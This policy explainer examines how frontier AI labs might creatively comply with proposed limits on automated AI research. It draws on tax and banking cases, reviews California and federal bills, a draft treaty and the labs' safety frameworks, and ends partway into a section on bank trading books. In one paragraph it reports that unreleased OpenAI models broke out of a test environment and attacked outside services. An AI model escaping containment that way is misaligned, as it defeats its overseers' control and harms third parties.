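# How frontier AI labs could comply creatively with limits on automated AI research

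## What creative compliance means, and what automated AI research is

Creative compliance means arranging one's affairs to meet the wording of a rule while escaping its intended effect. Legal scholars developed the idea by studying how companies handle tax and accounting rules. It now bears on artificial intelligence because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are handing a growing part of their research to the models, and legislators in California and people inside the labs have begun to ask for limits on this. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and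 mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

A limit on automated AI research works only if labs respond by doing less of that research. A lab could instead make a structuring move, which is a change in labels, entities, timing or measurement that alters how a rule treats an activity without changing the activity much. Tax and banking have a long, documented history of such moves. The claim that a frontier lab would make them is an inference from that history and from what labs have published about how they use their computers.

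### The letter of a rule and its purpose

The socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan set out the idea in a 1991 article on the elusive spirit of the law. As Regan (2014) summarises their account in *Tax Advisors and Conflicted Citizens*, advisers structure transactions, relationships or entities to follow the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substantive impact on the client as possible. McBarnet's 2001 working paper, *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, which became a book chapter in 2003, lists this among the ways people respond to a tax bill. Some pay willingly, some complain and pay, and some hide the income. Those with enough money or know-how can have lawyers rework the legal form of what they do until they can claim that the rule does not apply to them.

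According to McBarnet, creative compliance makes use of gaps in the law, express exemptions, and precise definitions and thresholds, which people can use to work out how to stay just outside them. Financial firms in Britain used to pay part of their staff's salaries in shares, because shares were not subject to national insurance, a levy on pay. When legislators extended the levy to anything traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to fine wine, which was not traded on one and which employees could turn into cash just as easily.

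In the 1980s, some British parent companies used a more elaborate scheme to keep subsidiaries' debts and losses out of their own accounts. The law required a parent to include them, but it defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. So a parent would take half the shares and let its bank take the other half, with each appointing half the directors. The parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so the parent won every vote even though the company didn't meet either condition for being a subsidiary. In 1989 Parliament replaced these conditions with a broader test based on who actually dominated the company.

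Creative compliance differs from both evasion and the kind of compliance legislators intend. Suppose a law lets a lab use at most 10 percent of its chips for automated AI research, and counts the chips by the department that holds them. The lab has 1,000 chips, and AI programs in its research department use 150 of them to design and run experiments. If the lab keeps using 150 but reports 100, it breaks the law, which is evasion. If it moves 50 chips to answering customers' questions, it does what the legislators hoped for. If it instead transfers 50 chips, along with the programs running on them, to a department called Product Quality that continues the same experiments, it complies creatively. The counted share drops from 15 percent to 10 without any false reporting, and the research continues at the same pace.

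McBarnet points out that in practice a scheme's legality remains uncertain until a court rules on it, and that many schemes succeed because nobody contests them. A scheme that fails in court usually escapes the penalties and stigma of fraud, which is a large part of its appeal. Some schemes do become fraudulent, and McBarnet quotes Australia's tax commissioner on arrangements "edging to the fraudulent". Picciotto (2004), in *Constructing Compliance*, adds that people often don't know what a rule requires, though the distinction between its letter and its spirit assumes they do. In a survey that Picciotto calls unscientific, half a dozen staff at a tax research centre gave significantly different answers about what an ordinary rule on deductions allowed. A lab and a regulator could likewise disagree in good faith about what counts as AI research, and a rule that depends on proving bad intent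 would be hard to enforce.

### Why the gap pays

McBarnet's explanation is that law is always open to interpretation and that some people treat it as material to work on. Victor Fleischer's explanation is about incentives. *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Fleischer 2010) defines the practice as exploiting a mismatch between what a deal does economically and how the rules treat it. The parties rearrange the deal so that regulation costs them less "without unduly altering the underlying economics". In the invented case, the 50 chips do the same work in either department but count towards the cap in only one. *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray 2026) notes that scholars do not agree on everything the term covers, but this core definition is enough here.

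The reward for creative compliance does not shrink as more firms collect it. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, gives the example of a bank that owns a share worth $100. The rules make the bank hold extra capital against the share at a cost of 1 percent, so the position costs $101. A derivative contract with the same gains and losses carries a charge of half a percent, so it costs $100.50. In an ordinary market, traders would buy the cheaper version and sell the more expensive one, which would push the two prices together. Trading cannot close a gap that regulation creates, so the gap lasts until the rule changes. Partnoy also objects to calling such deals "perfectly legal", and wants scholars to ask whether the people making them reasonably believed that they deserved the better treatment.

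In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Elizabeth Pollman discusses why firms don't engage in regulatory arbitrage all the time. She starts from Fleischer's list of constraints: the law itself, the cost of restructuring, the professional standards of advisers, ethics and politics. For an AI lab, the cost of restructuring deserves the most attention because it may be a weak constraint. Moving a factory is expensive, but a lab may be able to reassign chips in an afternoon.

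Bank regulation depends on a few ratios, and much of the documented gaming targets them. A bank's capital ratio is its loss-absorbing funds, chiefly shareholders' money, divided by its assets. Regulators usually first multiply each asset by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky they assume that kind of asset to be. Take a bank with $9 million of capital, $100 million of business loans weighted at 100 percent and $100 million of mortgages weighted at 50 percent. Its weighted assets are $150 million and its capital ratio is 6 percent. If it swaps the business loans for more mortgages, its weighted assets fall to $100 million and its ratio rises to 9 percent without the bank raising any capital. The higher ratio is justified if mortgages really are half as risky. If the bank picks mortgages that are riskier than their weight implies, the ratio makes the bank look safer than it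 is. The leverage ratio ignores risk weights and counts nearly all assets in full, so it is 4.5 percent (9 divided by 200) both before and after the swap. Regulators use it as a backstop, a second, cruder limit that constrains banks when they have gamed the main one.

The regulated quantity is whatever a limit counts or tests. Here it is a weighted sum of assets. For an AI lab it might be a share of compute (computing power counted in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations). A compute-share cap limits the fraction of a lab's compute that may go to a named kind of work. This share is a ratio too, and a lab can lower it by reducing the compute counted as that work or by increasing its total compute.

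### How a lab makes a model, and what AI now does of it

Researchers begin with experiments, small training runs that show whether a change to a model's design, data or training method helps. The ideas that work go into pretraining, a very long run in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as programming, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Evaluation tests what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. Serving, also called inference, means running the model to answer users. The stages overlap, and a lab usually runs all of them at once for several models.

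Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design, run and judge the experiments that produce better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the cycle that could follow, in which each AI system helps build a more capable successor. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study a more limited process, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test and people audit the results. They add that the most advanced work happens inside frontier labs, where outsiders see only what the labs publish.

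The labs' publications show a lot of automation, unevenly spread. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its own research staff, the company counted 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. These totals are weak evidence of how much the agents achieved. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. In October, agents succeeded without human help on 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. OpenAI cautioned that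 researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise is not a clean measure of ability. Chen and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own essay, report that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its software as of May.

People still choose the direction of research. Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, and staff still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a report on one team's tests of frontier agents, tentatively reaches a similar conclusion from a small sample. But the division of work between people and agents is changing. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which finds that the abilities that matter for AI research have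 become stronger and harder to measure.

In a single experiment, a human can come up with the idea, an agent can write the code and monitor the run, and a human can read the result. This makes a limit hard to draft, because the rule has to state how much of the work agents must do for the research to count as automated.

It also has to account for how easily a lab can move inputs from one use to another. The same chips can run an experiment, train a model or serve customers, because all three use much the same arithmetic. Reinforcement learning is even more similar to serving, since most of it consists of the model producing answers. An agent fixing a customer's code also uses a chip in the same way as one fixing the lab's own training code. But a large pretraining run needs thousands of chips wired closely together, so a scattered fleet that serves customers cannot easily do one.

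OpenAI has published one direct measurement of such switching. On 7 August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on that model to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up about 85 percent of the loss. Together these figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI kept to the restriction, which concerned the security of one model. If the restriction had been meant to slow research as a whole, the same response would have undone much of its effect, though how much depends on the value of experiments with weaker models. The data cover only one week at one company, but they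 are the best evidence available on how a lab reallocates compute in response to a rule.

Staff also move between teams. OpenAI's count of work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, EconoTimes reports, and the company attributed the rise partly to new hires and transfers from other teams. It also cited the aftermath of a July incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

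### How far the comparison with banks and taxpayers holds

The comparison holds best on the features that made creative compliance common. Limits on AI research will be technical. IFP proposes that policymakers specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them, and McBarnet's cases suggest that firms will study any such definition closely. Firms will also have good legal advice, which Regan notes is given in private, without the opponent or judge who would push back in court. And the gains from avoiding the limits would be large. EconoTimes reports that, when asked a hypothetical question, OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the coding agents. A lab whose staff value the agents that highly has a strong reason to look for a reading of the rule that lets it keep them.

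The comparison with tax is imperfect because there are so few frontier labs. Tax authorities deal with thousands of companies, see the same scheme many times and build up case law. A regulator of a handful of labs can't count on any of this. Each case of avoidance also matters more. Regan repeats an example from the legal scholar William Simon, in which a law reserves subsidised irrigation for farms under 160 acres and a large company splits its land into small holdings to qualify. The law still works if this happens a few times, but fails if it becomes common. With so few labs, avoidance by one could be enough to defeat a limit. On the other hand, a regulator can watch each lab far more closely than any tax office watches a taxpayer, and the labs employ many people who have publicly asked for restraint and might report a sham.

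The speed of AI progress is a harder problem. Britain could tolerate a short delay in updating its levy on pay when employers avoided it by paying staff in wine. But OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, which is less time than many legislatures need to amend a statute. A definition of automated research could therefore become outdated before anyone had tried to get round it.

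The biggest difference is how much of the harm can be repaired after a scheme is discovered. A tax authority that wins in court collects the money late but with interest, so the public loses little. Bank failures do damage that is harder to reverse, which makes banking the closer parallel. IFP wants early policy on automated AI research to focus on serious and irreversible harms, such as AI-enabled biological attacks or models that escape their developers' control, though it concedes that existing evidence makes these risks hard to evaluate. If the risks are real, a regulator that discovers a lab's structuring scheme a year late may be unable to undo the damage.

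## The limits proposed so far and what each one measures

By early December 2026, members of Congress and of the California legislature had proposed several limits on automated AI research, but neither body had passed one. Researchers had drafted a treaty, and the largest labs had written thresholds into their own safety policies. The July letter from frontier lab employees asked for tools to pace AI development, but legislators also have to decide what to count, whose activity to count and who does the counting. The proposals differ widely on these points, and a lab looking for a way around a limit would examine them first.

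### California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), is the proposal aimed most directly at how labs use their computers. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as sponsors. The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research* calls it the main bill in the legislature for slowing AI development. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, so the text may change a good deal.

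Becker fears that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, and he wants the state to be able "to throttle it back", as he put it in Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill with four main parts. The bill would cap the share of compute that labs devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. Labs would also publish a monthly report on how they use their compute, which independent evaluators would verify. The California Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter and adjust them.

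According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the monthly reports would divide compute into risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Accounts of the bill differ on how much of this compute the cap would cover. Focal News describes a cap on self-improvement alone. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, describes proportional limits on AI research and development. Data Governance Signal describes a cap on compute used to build more capable systems, which could include work that people do by hand.

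These readings can give very different results for the same lab. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips. It uses 500 to serve customers, 450 for research and development and 50 for risk mitigation, and AI agents run the experiments on 200 of the 450 research chips. Under a 30 percent cap on self-improvement work, the lab counts only the agents' 200 chips, or 20 percent, and already complies. If the cap covers all research and development, the lab counts 450 chips, or 45 percent, and has to move a third of them to other uses. If the drafters exclude the customer-serving chips from the total, the agents' 200 chips become 40 percent of 500, and the lab is over the cap even on the narrow reading.

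The state could also require a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation. If that minimum were 10 percent, the invented lab would need 50 more chips for safety work. It could meet the requirement by relabelling 50 research chips as safety chips, which would also lower its research share. A cap on research and a minimum for safety therefore both reward relabelling research as safety work, and some experiments could reasonably carry either label. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better researcher.

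The reports are less clear about when the limits would begin to apply. Focal News' first report describes the cap and the wait as routine requirements, with quarterly adjustments. But Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes a power to intervene that would depend on findings that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Data Governance Signal also reports that the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options before intervening. If findings are required, labs can dispute them before any limit applies, and the labs hold most of the evidence. But the requirement also protects labs from an agency that acts on weak evidence, and a limit based on a documented finding may be more likely to survive a court challenge. In either case, an agency that can adjust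 a limit every quarter can respond to a structuring move much faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

The waiting period also has a narrower and a broader version. A rule against using a new model "to train others" might cover only writing training data or grading another model's answers. Mowshowitz describes a delay before labs can use new models for any AI research and development, which would also cover debugging training code or picking the next experiment. Most of what OpenAI's agents do for its researchers seems to fall under only the broader version.

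Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, so it would also require a measure of speed. Because this rule picks firms by rank, a lab could leave the group without slowing down if a rival sped up. Data Governance Signal refers instead to large frontier developers, which would make coverage depend on size. Under either version, labs would first count their own compute. Evaluators checking the count would need access to records of what each chip was doing, and Becker said the cost of this evaluation was still being determined.

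Mowshowitz thinks SB 27 might go beyond shares and delays to allow full speed limits, and even absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance. The government would decide how the limits change over time. Such limits would depend on measuring what a model can do, which is much harder than counting chips.

### Bans, licences and a treaty

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a simpler bill on the same day. SB 11 would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, and a companion bill would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium avoids arguments about percentages, but its reach depends on how the banned activity is defined. One Focal News report defines recursive self-improvement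 as AI systems building more capable successors, while another refers to AI that can improve itself "without human intervention". OpenAI's current practice arguably meets the first definition but not the second, because its agents do much of the experimental work while people set priorities and judge the results.

A third California bill, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act (AB 1), sets no cap on research. According to Mowshowitz, it would strengthen SB 53, the state's existing AI transparency law, by placing evaluators inside labs and treating recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Its threshold of 10^25 operations applies to the computation used to train a model, and helps determine whom the law covers rather than restricting what they do. AB 1 may still matter to the other two bills because legislators could reuse its definition of recursive self-improvement.

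US Representative Ro Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to a CNBC report cited in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 29 September 2026). Criminal penalties make open defiance much riskier, but they could also help a lab that stays close to the wording. American courts tend to resolve serious doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a vague definition of self-improvement would weaken Khanna's bill more than it would a civil one. The bill would also need to define when the ban ends, since someone has to decide which safeguards are enough.

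Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a broader bill on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Because the ban applies to the system itself and not to how a lab builds it, a lab could in principle automate all its research without breaking the ban until it produced a system that met the definition, and by then the ban might be too late.

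Three further federal bills would control models through testing: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, so SB 27 could operate alongside them. The revised FRONTIER Act, published in November, adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

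Schiff's bill would require approval before a lab releases a model. Automated AI research happens mostly before release, when a lab uses a model internally for its own work. If approval applied only to release, a lab could use an unapproved model to develop its successor and apply for a licence later or not at all. SB 27's waiting period applies to this internal use, which is one reason to want it even if Congress passes a licensing law.

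The most restrictive proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would start far below the frontier, since outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. To enforce these limits, the parties would track AI chips and check how owners use any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

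A limit on training runs would not cover much of automated AI research, which consists largely of small experiments. The draft treaty therefore adds a legal ban on research that advances towards artificial general intelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can check the training limit by looking at chips, but enforcing the research ban would require knowing what people and agents are working on. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that new development methods could weaken the agreement.

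The Institute for Progress has proposed a looser approach called pacing, which combines thresholds for risky research with a reallocation of resources. Policymakers have not yet set the thresholds, so labs have little to work around.

### The labs' own thresholds

Frontier labs already set thresholds for automated AI research in their safety frameworks, the documents in which a lab states what precautions it will take as its models improve. A lab can rewrite its framework, so the definitions here come from specific dated versions.

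OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its "High" threshold at a model that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. A "Critical" model would be able to improve itself recursively. OpenAI proposed two signs of this: an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

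Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set one threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would reach a higher threshold if the whole AI field progressed as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate of 2018 to 2024. The company estimated that rate at about a 35-fold annual increase in effective compute, which accounts for both more computing and better algorithms. The higher threshold was therefore roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35) in one year.

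Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had a threshold for speed and one for automation. A model would meet the automation threshold if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable overall cost.

These definitions come closer to the real concern than a count of chips does, but they leave the lab a lot of discretion. A lab where agents do 95 percent of a junior researcher's work could say in good faith that it hasn't reached the "fully automate" threshold. The speed tests depend on the lab's own estimate of past progress, and they register an acceleration only once it is under way. Crossing most of these thresholds triggers stronger security or a written safety argument, but the research can continue. OpenAI's Critical threshold was the exception, because it came with a promise to stop.

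| Proposal and status | Regulated quantity | Covers | Who measures | Boundary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27 (Becker), introduced 7 December 2026 | Share of compute, and time before internal use | Five fastest-moving labs, by Becker's account | Labs report, independent evaluators verify, state office adjusts limits | "Recursive self-improvement", "risk mitigation" |
| SB 11 (McNerney), introduced 7 December 2026 | Whether the activity takes place | Developers of self-improving AI | — | "Recursive self-improvement" |
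| AB 1 (Bauer-Kahan), introduced 7 December 2026 | Training compute (for coverage) and assessed risk | Frontier developers | Evaluators placed inside labs | 10^25 operations, "catastrophic risk" |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna), planned as of 29 September 2026 | Whether the activity takes place | Developers of self-improving AI | — | "Self-improving AI", federal "safeguards" |
| Sanders bill, unveiled 23 September 2026 | What a system can do | Developers of superintelligence | New federal AI department | "Superintelligence" |
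| SAFE AI (discussion draft), MONITOR and FRONTIER, all on the table by 4 December 2026 | Results of model evaluations | Developers of advanced models | New regulator in the Commerce Department | "Dangerous" models, and release under MONITOR |
| Draft treaty, published November 2025 | Size of training runs, and subject of research | Labs in member countries | Treaty parties, by tracking chips and inspecting their use | 10^24 operations, research towards general AI |
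| Institute for Progress, policy proposal of 2026 | Research activities that pose severe risks | Frontier labs | For policymakers to decide | Thresholds still to be set |
| Lab frameworks, versions of 2025 | Capability and speed of progress | The lab itself | The lab itself | "Fully automate", multiples of past progress |

### Objections to having limits at all

Some objections concern the harm a flawed limit could do. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but writes that he would not have a year earlier, because he feared the state would implement such a law poorly or too aggressively. He now considers the risk worth taking because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects self-improvement to take a decade, or to level off by itself, has much less reason to accept that risk.

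Mowshowitz argues that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, in reply to an objection he expects, that laws aimed only at frontier labs help those labs by shutting out competitors. This seems right for SB 27, because its cap would restrict the leaders and leave smaller rivals free. But if a sixth lab, or one abroad, can do the work that the first five have given up, the limit may change who reaches self-improving AI first without delaying it much.

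Supporters reply that labs can't slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the research firm Guidelight AI Standards, spoke in favour of SB 27 at its launch. He said companies skip basic safety practices because none is willing to fall behind, White reports. A common limit removes this pressure among the labs it covers. Some employees of these labs seem to want one. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both SB 27 and AB 1, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support them too, according to Mowshowitz. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, likes AB 1 and parts of SB 27 but worries about fractional compute caps.

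A more basic objection is that nobody knows how to draw the line. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on whether governments should set red lines that no developer may cross, and they doubted that a red line for this kind of work could be both concrete and meaningful. Almost all preferred measures based on transparency. The sample is small, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, before much of the automation that OpenAI has since reported. Still, most of the researchers took the danger seriously, so indifference doesn't explain their doubts about red lines.

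The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is concrete enough that two inspectors with the same records should agree on whether a run exceeded it, but a great deal of automated research fits under it. Anthropic's threshold of automating a junior researcher's job describes something that matters, but honest assessors could disagree for months about whether a model has reached it. Monthly compute reports of the kind SB 27 requires are close to what the interviewed researchers favoured. They would have some value even if the cap failed, because they would show regulators which categories were growing.

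### Four kinds of limit

The proposals use four kinds of limit, often in combination. One is a cap on a share, such as SB 27's compute-share cap. The bill's minimum for risk mitigation is a similar rule, but it sets a floor instead of a ceiling. To apply either, a regulator has to know the total, how much of it goes to the regulated category, and which work belongs in that category. A cap on a share also loosens as a lab grows. If a lab doubles its fleet from 1,000 chips to 2,000, a 30 percent cap allows 600 chips of restricted work instead of 300, and each chip may achieve more as the agents improve. Quarterly reviews would have to lower the percentage steadily to hold the amount of research constant.

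A threshold on size or capability applies only above a fixed point. The treaty's training limit is a threshold on size, while the labs' frameworks set thresholds on capability. OpenAI's leaders have also suggested capability thresholds based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A regulator needs only one measurement, but a small difference near the threshold can decide whether the limit applies, so a lab has good reason to stop just short of it or to influence the test.

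SB 11, Khanna's planned bill and the treaty's research clause ban activities, and the Sanders bill bans a product. A ban allows none of what it covers, so a lab that wants to continue has to argue that its work is something else. The definition also matters more in a ban than in the other kinds of limit. If a cap's definition is slightly too broad, the regulator can raise the percentage to compensate, but an overbroad ban stops legitimate work, so drafters have a reason to choose narrow wording that is easier to escape.

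A required delay only postpones the work. SB 27's wait before internal use is the clearest example, and a licence requirement works like a delay of uncertain length. The regulator has to know when the delay starts, which is hard if a lab updates a model continuously and can choose which version to call new. But a fixed delay has an advantage over a share cap because it restricts more as progress accelerates. If a lab finishes a stronger model every 90 days and must wait 30 days before using it for research, its best model is unavailable for a third of the time. If automation cuts the cycle to 45 days, the same wait makes it unavailable for two-thirds of the time.

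## Relabelling restricted work as permitted work

A rule that restricts some kinds of work and permits others gives firms a reason to describe restricted work as permitted work. Under a compute-share cap, a lab could relabel capability research (work that makes models more capable) as safety work or serving customers. No frontier lab has operated under such a cap, so the evidence comes mainly from tax and banking, where officials have long tried to check how firms classify their own activities.

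### Research that companies reported but did not do

Governments give tax breaks for research, so companies overstate how much they do, whereas a lab under a cap on automated AI research would want to understate it. In both cases, the firm relabels work to put it in the category that benefits it most.

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that taxes a company's profits at 15 percent if it spends a large enough share of its revenue on research and development (R&D). A reform in 2008 set the ordinary tax rate at 25 percent and the research threshold at 3 percent of revenue for large firms, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 6 percent for small ones. The lower rate applies to all of a firm's profits, so a small increase in reported research spending can save a firm a lot of tax if it takes the firm over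 the threshold. A hypothetical large company with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million and research spending of 7 million would need to spend 9 million on research to qualify. If it reclassified 2 million yuan of office costs as research, its tax bill would fall by 3 million.

The economists used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending just above the threshold for their own size, but firms did not cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms paid low tax rates before 2008, so they had little reason to join the programme. After the reform ended those rates, they began to cluster at 3 percent too.

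Clustering alone doesn't prove relabelling, since firms could have reached the threshold by doing more research. To distinguish the two explanations, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounting lists R&D under administrative expenses. If a firm relabels office costs as research, its other administrative expenses should fall by the same amount. Those expenses fell abruptly at each threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

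The economists fitted a model to the large firms and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported R&D on average. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. The programme also increased real research, by 16.4 percent at the median participating firm. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and part of the drop in office costs may reflect money that firms really moved into research. The main results barely changed when the economists assumed that this explained a quarter of the drop.

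Firms could also have raised their research share by understating their sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that they did. The tax authority holds invoices from each firm's trading partners, which makes sales hard to falsify, and managers may not want to report low sales because they are judged partly on sales. Nobody outside the firm keeps a comparable record of whether an employee's trip was for research or for general management. The model suggests that overstating research by a little is easy but gets much harder as the amount grows, and that a bigger tax cut leads to more relabelling. A compute cap would probably work the same way, in that a lab would gain more from relabelling the further it was over the cap and the more it valued the restricted research.

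### What happened when Britain asked for evidence

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, finds false claims for research tax relief more directly by examining a random sample of claims. For 2020-21 this raised its estimate of error and fraud from 3.6 percent of the relief's cost to 16.7 percent, according to ICAEW, an accountants' professional body. HMRC's estimates count research labels that were wrong through honest mistakes or carelessness as well as fraud, so they don't show how often firms were exploiting the label.

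HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) puts the rate for 2021-22 at 17.6 percent, or £1.3 billion. About half the claims from small and medium-sized firms were at least partly wrong, and 30 percent were entirely wrong. HMRC wrote to thousands of care homes about the rules because advisers were approaching businesses that rarely do research. In an illustrative case from the report, an adviser persuades a restaurant that developing recipes qualifies. The restaurant receives £4,000 in relief and pays the adviser £1,600 of it. A year later HMRC asks for the full £4,000 back, with interest.

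HMRC then tightened the rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to send supporting information with every claim and name a responsible officer and any advisers who helped. Previously, about half of claimants sent nothing extra. For accounting periods from April 2023, HMRC required advance notice of claims, and it later stopped paying most relief through advisers. HMRC also expanded its compliance staff from about 100 to more than 500, and in 2023-24 it checked 17 percent of claims, up from 10 percent the year before.

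The error rate fell to 9.9 percent in 2022-23, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* puts the rate for 2023-24 at 6.4 percent, or £493 million, with a plausible range of 3.8 to 11.1 percent. In the scheme for smaller firms, the rate fell from 25.8 percent in 2021-22 to 11.1 percent in 2023-24, though the change in the final year was too small to distinguish from chance. HMRC's illustrative overall rate for the two years since is 5.3 percent. The government's auditor still considers the errors large enough to qualify its opinion on the spending.

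This is the best evidence that officials can reduce false labelling, but it doesn't show which measure worked. HMRC changed the rules, hired staff and publicised the problem within a few years. Some companies, including some entitled to the relief, may have stopped claiming just because they feared a check. Tax Adviser's *R&D changes risk discouraging genuine innovation* reports that first-time applicants to the smaller firms' scheme fell from more than 13,000 to 7,230 in 2022-23, before the major reforms took effect. It also reports a warning from the Association of Taxation Technicians that cost and complexity may be putting off genuine claimants. ICAEW's *New HMRC tool for R&D tax relief claims* (2025) notes that members of the accountants' body also describe compliance costs as a barrier. In May 2026 HMRC began a year-long pilot that gives smaller firms free guidance on difficult points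 before they claim, according to ACCA's *Research and Development tax relief update*.

### Moving assets between a bank's two books

Banks divide their assets between a trading book, for those they expect to sell soon, and a banking book, for those they expect to keep, such as loans. Regulators base the capital required for the trading book mainly on how much prices might move, and for the banking book mainly on whether borrowers might default. A bank can therefore have to hold different amounts of capital against the same bond, depending on which book it is in.

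For years, whether a position belonged in a bank's trading book or its banking book depended largely on the bank's intent. The 2019 text of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Boundary between the banking book and the trading book* defined the trading book as positions held "with trading intent" or to hedge other trading positions. The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, had already concluded in a 2012 review that intent was subjective and hard to police. Before the 2008 financial crisis, capital requirements were often lower for the trading book, and banks had put complex credit products there that turned out to be very hard to sell.

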